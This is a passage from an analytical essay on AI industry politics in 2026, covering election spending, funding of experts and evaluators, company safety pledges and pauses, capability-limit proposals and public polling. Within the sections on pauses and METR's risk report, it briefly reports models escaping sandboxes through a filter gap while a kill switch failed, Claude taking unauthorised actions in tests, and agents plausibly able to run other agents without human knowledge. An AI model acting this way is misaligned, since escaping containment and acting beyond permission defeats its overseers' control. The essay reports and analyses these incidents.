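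Most Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost. Democrats did well generally that night, so these defeats are weak evidence of what voters thought about AI rules. In Florida, the network that wants light regulation supported a Democrat, who won. Party loyalty and local issues probably mattered more than AI rules both there and in Nebraska, so Florida's result is not clearly a victory for light regulation, nor Nebraska's for safeguards.

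Success rates can also overstate a super PAC's influence, because it can improve its record by giving small amounts to candidates who would have won anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself, advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

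Headlines about the combined election losses of the crypto and AI industries also need careful reading. The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. The crypto industry spent $64 million of the losing money on one Senate race in Ohio.

Election results also don't show whether the threat of campaign spending deters legislators. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future attack Bores might decide not to introduce a safety bill, even if the network spent nothing to oppose it. The network still had just over $20 million after the election. Public First's money counters this threat, because supporters of regulation can expect at least some help. Interviews with legislators who dropped or weakened AI bills would be better evidence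 of deterrence than vote counts.

### Does the money buy votes?

The Campaign Legal Center, a group that supports stricter rules on political money, argues in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) that corporations tend to get "the policies they bought and paid for". It counts more than $180 million in donations from AI companies and their leaders before the midterms, and treats the industry's spending as one effort to drown out the public. But the two networks were trying to elect people who would vote in opposite ways on some of the same bills, so their combined spending overstates what either could buy. The group's concern about ordinary people's influence still applies, because voters who couldn't give $25 million had little say in which candidates the networks chose.

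Political scientists have found it hard to show that donations change how politicians vote, partly because donors usually support politicians who already agree with them. In 2003 Stephen Ansolabehere and two colleagues reviewed about 40 studies of donations and votes in Congress. Roughly three-quarters of the results showed either no significant effect or an effect opposite to the one expected. The review predates super PACs.

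The evidence that donations buy access is stronger. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with some of its members who were donors. They randomly chose which offices to tell that these members were donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend when their office knew. This suggests that AI companies' money could influence which arguments lawmakers hear, even if it rarely changes a vote directly.

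### What Anthropic's $40 million could pay for

Anthropic's donations can't pay for election campaigns, although people often describe Public First as Anthropic's answer to Leading the Future. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, and specified that the group could use the money only for public education and policy work (Anthropic, 2026). Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network.

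Anthropic's first gift to Public First could not be spent on elections, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic disclosed this restriction only after a journalist asked whether the donation complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. By then, many news organisations had reported that the company was funding campaigns. Transformer argued that this mistake helped Public First by making it look like a richer opponent than it was. Anthropic may therefore have influenced politicians through the gift despite the restriction.

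Restricted money can also help a group's election work indirectly. Tax rules bar a non-profit like Public First Action from making election campaigning its main activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that campaigning must stay below half of all spending. If the group had only $40 million from other donors, it could spend just under $20 million on elections. If Anthropic's $40 million were added and paid for public education, nearly all of the other $40 million could go to elections. Anthropic's statement does not show whether this happened.

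Education and campaigning are hard to tell apart. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and urging people to call him about AI safeguards. The advertisement did not tell people how to vote, so it may not count as campaigning under the tax rules.

### Who pays the experts

Lawmakers who distrust lobbyists need other people to explain AI to them, and a few rich donors pay many of those people. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service, for AI fellows to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics told Politico that this network was focusing policymakers in Washington on distant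 catastrophes and on licensing rules that would help the leading companies.

The donors had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Horizon and its defenders replied that the programme promoted no particular policy and that fellows answered to the offices they joined.

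Less than two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Both programmes filled a gap that Congress had helped to create in 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Donors can affect what Congress hears even when fellows give their honest opinions. If a donor pays for ten people who worry about extinction and nobody pays for people who study faulty welfare software, senators will hear more about extinction.

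Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority by 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, which counts against the idea that it took up AI safety to protect Anthropic's profits. The research it funded did not always reach alarming conclusions, either. Katja Grace, whose surveys of AI researchers it helped to fund, told Scientific American that she had written one of the best accounts of the case against expecting AI to cause extinction.

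The conflict of interest could soon become much larger. Anthropic's founders have pledged shares worth about $110 billion at the offer price. If they gave 5 per cent of that to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $550 million a year, several times what Open Philanthropy was giving it in the early 2020s. Researchers who hoped for some of that money would have a reason to soften their criticism of Anthropic, whatever they thought of the danger. The founders could reduce the problem by giving the money to independent funders who don't tell them which researchers applied.

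### Company money in universities

Technology companies also pay for a large share of academic AI research. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the careers of 135 professors who worked on AI at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 83 whose funding they could trace, 48 (58 per cent) had received money from a large technology company. In a smaller group who worked on AI ethics, 32 of 33 had a financial tie to such a company, counting past jobs and internships.

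The true share among the 135 professors could be as low as 36 per cent, if none of those with unknown funding had taken company money, or as high as 74 per cent, if all of them had. The professors also came from four of the world's richest and best-connected computer science departments, and companies probably give less to ordinary ones.

The Abdallas compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which for decades paid for research that cast doubt on the harm of smoking. They argued that funding academics helps both industries look responsible, influence which questions researchers ask, and find experts who will speak on their side.

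The evidence linking funding to conclusions is stronger for tobacco. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero analysed 106 review articles on passive smoking. Among reviews whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 94 per cent concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the others. The Abdallas counted the professors who had taken money but did not compare their conclusions about AI with those of unfunded professors. Researchers could make that comparison using published papers on a disputed subject such as facial recognition.

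The comparison with tobacco companies also fits risk warnings poorly, because those companies paid scientists to say their product was safe. It fits better where a company has tried to control research on harms that could cost it money. Timnit Gebru said Google fired her in 2020 during a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, though Google said she had resigned.

The Abdallas' figures weaken one argument for the companies' sincerity, which is that university researchers worry about existential risk as much as industry researchers do. If many professors receive company money, their views are less independent than they seem.

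### METR and the companies it tests

The dispute over independence matters most for third-party evaluators, because Amodei's pacing plan would put them inside every frontier AI company. Anthropic has suggested METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, as an evaluator. Olson reported that sceptics in the industry cite a long list of financial and personal ties between METR and Anthropic. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use free access to the companies' models, and take money from donors who worry about extinction.

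METR's origins explain some of the suspicion. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI, and METR began as part of a research centre started by Amodei's former colleague Paul Christiano. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR had "not accepted payment from frontier AI labs for running evaluations". She also wrote that METR had to compete with those companies for staff, since judging their safety arguments requires people who understand the latest research. Such people can probably earn far more at Anthropic.

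METR says on its website that it is "funded by donations" and promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. It acknowledges that companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units by which they bill for model use. By contrast, Epoch AI, another research group, lists xAI and Anthropic among its past clients on its *Support us* page, for evaluating models and for a small pilot of a new benchmark.

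A company's power to refuse future access is a bigger problem than free tokens. METR can raise money from other donors, but only Anthropic can let it test an unreleased Anthropic model. An evaluator that needs the company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it, even if it accepts no money.

METR has published some findings that are unfavourable to AI companies. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

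METR's more recent work has been more alarming. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. Critics who regard fear of AI as good publicity won't be reassured by a frightening finding, even though an auditor who reports bad news usually looks independent. They should give more weight to a report that a company's safety measures don't work as it claims, since no company benefits from that.

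According to METR's summary of the report, companies could also approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control over its conclusions. This approval step protects trade secrets and security details, and without it the companies might have shown METR much less. It also prevents readers from fully checking the conclusions. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover METR's relationships with companies and its funding as well as the models.

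METR has been open about the limits of its role. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR did not mean to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. The reviewers had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of their questions in good faith, and they warned that their methods would not hold up against a company that tried to deceive them.

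### How auditors and bank supervisors handle the problem

Financial auditors and bank supervisors have faced the same conflicts for much longer. American law deals with these conflicts by controlling who chooses examiners, what they may see and how soon they may take jobs with the companies they examine.

| | Auditors of listed companies | Supervisors of large banks | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company | Public agencies, partly from compulsory fees on banks | Donors, with free model access from companies |
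| Who chooses the examiner | A committee of the company's independent directors | The agency | METR and the company must agree |
| Access to the company | Required by law | Required by law | Voluntary |
| Taking a job with the company | One-year wait before senior finance jobs | One-year wait for senior examiners | No legal limit |

METR does better than a commercial auditor on payment and worse on everything else in the table. A law that gave evaluators a right of access would remove much of the companies' leverage. Dave Karpf worries that evaluators would end up applying for jobs at the companies they test. Making them wait a year before taking such a job would partly address this, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit unless someone paid them more.

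Legal powers do not guarantee independence, because people who work inside a company every day can come to share its views even if it doesn't pay them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked the finance professor David Beim to examine its failures before the financial crisis, and he found that its staff had been too deferential to the banks. In 2012 the New York Fed dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner working inside Goldman Sachs. She said that her managers had pressed her to soften a finding about the bank's rules on conflicts of interest, and she had secretly recorded some of their meetings. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit.

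An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a different remedy. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random half of the 473 factories in the study. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit, and the factories also reduced their pollution.

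A government could do much the same for AI by charging every frontier AI company a fee and letting a public body assign the evaluators. Random assignment requires several competent organisations, though, and few are comparable to METR. Olson reported that some people with Washington ties were considering starting their own evaluation organisation. It would help if they came from outside the circle that produced METR and Anthropic, because changing who pays evaluators doesn't change the beliefs they already share with the company. Two teams with different backgrounds could test the same model separately and publish where they disagreed.

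## Whether the companies act as if they believed their warnings

A costly signal is an act that is easier for someone who holds a belief than for someone who only pretends to hold it. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value degrees. If capable people find a degree easier to earn, employers can learn something about ability from it even if the course taught nothing useful. An AI company can similarly signal that it believes its warnings by giving up sales or time. A leader who thinks a model might kill people loses less by delaying it than one who sees only the lost revenue.

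Bayes' rule shows why such an act should count for more than a warning. Suppose an onlooker starts with even odds that an AI leader is sincere or strategic, meaning that the leader warns only to gain an advantage. The numbers here are invented. A sincere leader has a 90 per cent chance of issuing a public warning and a strategic one has a 60 per cent chance. Once the leader has issued one, the probability of sincerity is

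0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The warning has raised it only from 50 to 60 per cent. The leader then does something expensive, which a sincere leader would do half the time and a strategic one only 10 per cent of the time. Starting from 60 per cent, the probability becomes

0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.88

If the leader passes up the chance to act, the probability that they are sincere falls from 60 to about 45 per cent. The drop is limited because half of sincere leaders would also pass it up, for example because they feared losing to a careless rival. If the act requires so little sacrifice that 40 per cent of strategic leaders would do it, doing it raises the probability only to 65 per cent. Most disputes about the companies' conduct are about the share of strategic leaders who would have done the same.

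### OpenAI's promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves. It promised the team, over four years, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing about six people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to its 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power.

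Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had much more to do. The company said it was spreading the remaining researchers across other teams so that safety would be part of all its research. This change may have been sensible, but it did not explain what had happened to the computing power, and OpenAI published no figures that could have answered that question.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing capacity OpenAI had in mid-2023 and none of what it added later. If the company's capacity had doubled every year, that fifth would have come to about 5 per cent of its total use over the four years. Failing to deliver even that would be fairly strong evidence that OpenAI put products ahead of safety when the two competed, though it would not show that its leaders had never meant the promise.

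That same month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo was among those who refused. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. Vox then published company documents signed by Altman that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

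A company that believed it might be building something catastrophic would have unusually strong reasons to want former employees to speak freely, since they would be among the first to know if it was neglecting safety. OpenAI nonetheless had a clause asking departing staff not to criticise it. Many companies do the same, and lawyers may have written the clause without thinking about safety. OpenAI gave up very little by dropping it after newspapers had found it.

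### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic made two decisions in the last week of February 2026 that give opposing evidence about whether it believes its own warnings. On the 24th it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety policy published in 2023. The original committed Anthropic to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its rivals did. The new version says the company would delay a model if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic also promised regular public reports on risk. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* described the change as a choice to race rivals instead of delaying risky AI.

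Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors went ahead. Critics answered that the new duties were mostly ways to gather information about danger, and that none would stop the company from building the next model.

Both accounts fit the facts, since a sincere leader who feared careless rivals might drop a promise to stop while they continued. But for more than two years, the old promise had helped Anthropic attract safety-minded recruits and earn a reputation for caution. The company withdrew it as it came closer to having to keep it. Dave Karpf, who doubts that conscience can withstand competition, could reasonably cite this as evidence for his view.

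In the other decision, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The two had signed a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and set a deadline of 27 February, but Amodei said no. According to Atlas Daily, which credits Axios, the department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the department's classified networks.

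Amodei said that current AI was too unreliable to choose targets without a person, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with people's data. Officials replied that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Gavin Baker objected on much the same grounds to a few people controlling AI.

The $200 million contract was a small loss for Anthropic, whose revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year. The label was a much greater threat, because companies that supply the military might have had to stop using Claude too. Anthropic also gained from the dispute, as its app became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. A critic could therefore call the refusal good publicity, but Amodei knew of the government's threats before he refused and could hardly have counted on the downloads.

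Anthropic's two refusals are some of the best evidence that it will accept losses for a principle. They are weaker evidence that it fears extinction, because both were about what people might do with AI, not about losing control of it. OpenAI's part in the affair is harder to judge. Atlas Daily wrote that OpenAI's deal left room for surveillance of US citizens. OpenAI said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, and it tightened the wording after the criticism.

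### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused some frontier work and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment for testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the July attack on Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's published safety framework requires protections for such a model during development, so the company seems to have done what it promised in this case.

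The new monitoring required about 20 per cent more computing power, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI had coincidentally promised the same percentage to its superalignment team. The new spending went on monitoring existing models, which protects the company's business as well as the public.

Anthropic said in mid-August that it saw no need to pause. About two weeks later, it paused some training after finding that Claude had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' usual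 protections against hacking for those tests, so the incidents did not show how Claude behaved for customers.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. The switch meant to shut it down failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and said it would resume only after adding safeguards. Experts interviewed by the Russian business site BFM.ru for *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили* (2026) doubted that OpenAI would give its competitors time, and thought it might have paused partly for publicity.

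These pauses are weaker evidence than they first appear, because almost any company would stop after its kill switch failed. Carrying on would risk lawsuits and perhaps a government order. The pauses do count against the idea that marketing departments invented the danger, since companies rarely take engineers off new features to deal with a problem they made up.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary changes were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and thought the companies still lacked serious preventive controls. When a company can start and end a pause by itself, outsiders learn little about what it would do if stopping became very expensive.

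### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic's next delay, which did not follow an accident, was the main step of several that the company was taking by itself. Amodei (2026) announced them on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay did not affect any product customers could already use.

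Amodei said Anthropic would use the time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could lengthen. Nolan (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

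Five months earlier, in June, Anthropic had argued that a pause by one laboratory would achieve little because it would change who led the field without creating the wider deliberation that was needed (Quartz, 2026). A six-week delay is much less than the pause it was then discussing, so the two positions are compatible. But the November decision shows that Anthropic had more room to slow down alone than its June argument suggested. The decision also partly met David Sacks's September dare to slow down without waiting for the government.

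How much Anthropic risked by delaying depends on how close its competitors were. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it risked nearly half its lead. He estimated that Chinese companies were usually 6 to 12 months behind, so Anthropic risked between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over them.

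Others suspected that Anthropic was giving up very little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Four days later, Anthropic published a chart that made this more plausible. It showed three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press. The November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest Anthropic had released, so the company could start its next model late without giving up much.

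One commenter replied that any insider who knew the pause was fake would probably expose it. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from work on new abilities to safety, and thought OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have lost no ground to its closest rival by delaying, though it did give up a chance to pull further ahead.

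The embedded evaluators could help settle this. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had begun working with them, as he had committed to do in September, and he had described verifying a company's safety commitments as part of their job. With access like an employee's, they could check whether Anthropic had booked computing power for pretraining in November and what it did with that power instead. Their findings would be more credible if they did not depend on Anthropic for access.

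Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. If delaying a model makes a company more valuable, a strategic leader would do it willingly, and the delay would be poor evidence that the leader believed the warnings. But one morning's trading is hard to interpret, partly because there were also rumours that weekend, reported by Nolan, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Some experts thought the rumours overblown, and the company had not confirmed them. AI shares had fallen after Amodei's first essay on pacing, so he had little reason to expect a rise this time.

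Anthropic also adopted a waiting period, which *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a new model lets researchers do 20 per cent more work than the old one, Anthropic loses the equivalent of 2.8 days' work by waiting 14 days, and would lose 18 days' work by waiting 90. Critics can fairly say that Anthropic chose a burden it would barely notice. Its defence is that this is a trial, and that a longer wait would be much easier to bear if its rivals had to wait as well.

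In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought the record was more mixed. In his view, Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and sometimes circumstances leave it no choice. He also noted that Amodei concedes that a company can set an example without being in the lead. This weakens the argument that Anthropic must stay in the lead to make the industry safer.

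Some of Anthropic's former allies had gone further by then. Days before its shares began trading, a coalition organised by the non-profit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco offices to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, Nolan reported. These critics think a company that believed its warnings would not use its models to build their successors. Amodei answers that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but nobody can test that promise unless that happens.

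The essay did change Anthropic's position on state laws. Anthropic's leaked October draft bill would have overridden the main parts of several state laws. In the essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who had attacked the draft, strongly agreed with both new positions. They will be better evidence that Anthropic believes its warnings once they appear in a bill it is lobbying for.

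### Rival proposals for a limit

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the day Amodei's essay appeared. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman called for evolving limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going past each limit. They wanted companies to keep competing within the limits because, they wrote, competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". The education technologist Stephen Downes (2026), in a response also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

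His objection has some force, because a limit that moves whenever companies are ready to pass it might never stop anyone. How strict the limit would be depends on who judges the safeguards and how capability is measured. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that gives the correct next word an average probability (geometric mean) of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use its logarithm, called the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions.

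Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, including those for an unreleased model. He acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where the company stood, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for accepting "a real cost to itself". Kokotajlo also thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own curve. Anthropic's founders had hoped for this kind of imitation, but in this case Anthropic was following OpenAI.

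Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures but argued that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The largest is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. His examples were older OpenAI models (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

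Kaplan also thought companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and it said flawed ones had contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan proposed tracking a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research, alongside loss.

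Each measure would suit some companies better than others. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53. A limit on computing power might therefore have missed some of the most capable models.

| What the limit would measure | Whom it would stop first | Whom it would suit |
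|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Companies that train the largest models | Companies that train efficiently, apparently including Anthropic |
| Pretraining loss | The company with the best model after pretraining | Companies that gain most from reinforcement learning |
| Overall ability of the finished model | The company with the most capable model | Followers, and whoever designs the test |
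| How much AI speeds up AI research | Companies that have automated most of their research | Companies that rely more on people |

A limit on loss would not restrict progress like the jump from GPT-4o to o1, so a suspicious reader could see OpenAI's choice of measure as self-serving. But OpenAI had also reported a steep recent fall in its loss, so the limit could have stopped it early. The two companies' published curves don't reliably show which company the limit would stop first, because each measured its own models.

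Kaplan's reply is open to the same suspicion, because using Anthropic's internal score would give the company some influence over the threshold. An outside organisation could remove that advantage by running the tests. His other suggestions are harder to explain as self-interest. He argued for closing the loophole for reinforcement learning, which Anthropic could have exploited itself. A limit on how much AI speeds up AI research would also affect Anthropic early, because Claude was contributing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, according to a June report in Quartz.

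Requiring safeguards before each step would favour large companies whichever measure they adopted. OpenAI can absorb a 20 per cent computing overhead more easily than a start-up can, and the company that satisfies the judges first can move on first. But the leaders would still lose time whenever they reached a limit before their safeguards were ready, and rivals could use that time to catch up. A company gives up almost nothing by proposing such a limit. It would give stronger evidence that it believed its warnings if it named a specific number before its own models reached it, and then stopped at that number.

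## Whether suspicion weakens support for AI rules

Most Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies, and most also want rules for those companies. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 per cent opposed it. At least 60 per cent of respondents must therefore have both distrusted the leaders and supported the standards.

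Suspicion has not stopped the public from wanting AI rules, but it could still reduce support for particular ones, especially those the companies propose. It may also matter more among officials than among voters.

### What people say they want

When Quinnipiac gave people four options for the pace of AI development, 47 per cent wanted US companies to slow down and 30 per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent about right and 8 per cent too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about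 half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

Most Americans wanted rules for AI before the leaders' warnings of 2026. A 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security, found that 97 per cent of US adults wanted some rules for AI safety and security. Eighty per cent wanted them even if AI developed more slowly, and 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI products. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation, includes these figures in its collection of polls, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn’t Buying It*. Earlier warnings may also have done little to create this demand. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found little strong evidence that prominent statements about AI risk had increased public interest in regulating it.

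The polls showing the highest support are the least informative, because respondents can agree that AI needs "rules" without accepting any trade-off. Results also depend on the options offered. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause, 64 per cent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. That is about twice the share who chose to stop in Quinnipiac's poll, where people could choose a slowdown instead. Polls that force a choice between policies are more informative. One example is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. However, the institute is an advocacy group, and it wrote the alternatives.

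Support for rules is also shallow. Because AI ranks low among most voters' worries, a politician who ignores the majority takes little risk.

### What the totals cannot show

National totals cannot show whether distrust raises or lowers support for rules. In Quinnipiac's figures, 74 per cent distrust the leaders and 86 per cent support independent standards. Those totals could come from a population in which people who distrust the leaders are more likely than others to support standards, or from one in which they are less likely to.

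| | Support among people who distrust the leaders | Support among everyone else | Total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust goes with more support | 92% | 69% | 86% |
| Distrust goes with less support | 82% | 97% | 86% |

Even a breakdown like this would not show what distrust causes. Fear of AI may lead someone both to distrust the companies and to want strict rules, without either attitude affecting the other.

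In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tried to separate trust in AI companies from trust in government and in AI itself, using a mid-2023 survey of 1,099 US adults. Among people with similar demographics and similar levels of the other two kinds of trust, one standard deviation more trust in AI companies was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI development and 0.11 less for banning some advanced AI. Trust in government had the opposite association, with 0.23 more support for a slowdown and 0.20 more for bans.

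Fear of AI explains part of this. When the researchers also accounted for how risky people thought AI was, the association between trusting companies and opposing a slowdown fell by about half, to 0.14, and the association between trusting companies and opposing bans disappeared. Perceived risk predicted these views much more strongly than any kind of trust did. But distrust of the companies may make people think AI is riskier, in which case the smaller figure leaves out some of the effect of distrust. A single survey can't show whether the distrust or the fear came first.

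The results also suggest why general cynicism does not turn into a demand for regulation. People who distrust companies tend to distrust government too, and the effects of the two kinds of distrust nearly cancel out. On the first set of figures, someone whose trust in both is one standard deviation below average would support a slowdown only 0.04 standard deviations more than average.

Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 US adults about regulatory capture. Forty-three per cent thought the regulations AI companies had proposed were primarily designed to benefit the companies, by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Nine per cent thought they were primarily meant to protect the public, 15 per cent thought the two aims were equal, and 33 per cent were unsure.

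Of the same respondents, 89 per cent wanted third-party evaluators to review the most powerful AI systems before release, and 81 per cent wanted the federal government to be able to block a system that posed a risk. Even if everyone who did not want outside review belonged to the suspicious 43 per cent, at least seven in ten of that group must have supported it. By the same reasoning, more than half of the group must have supported the power to block.

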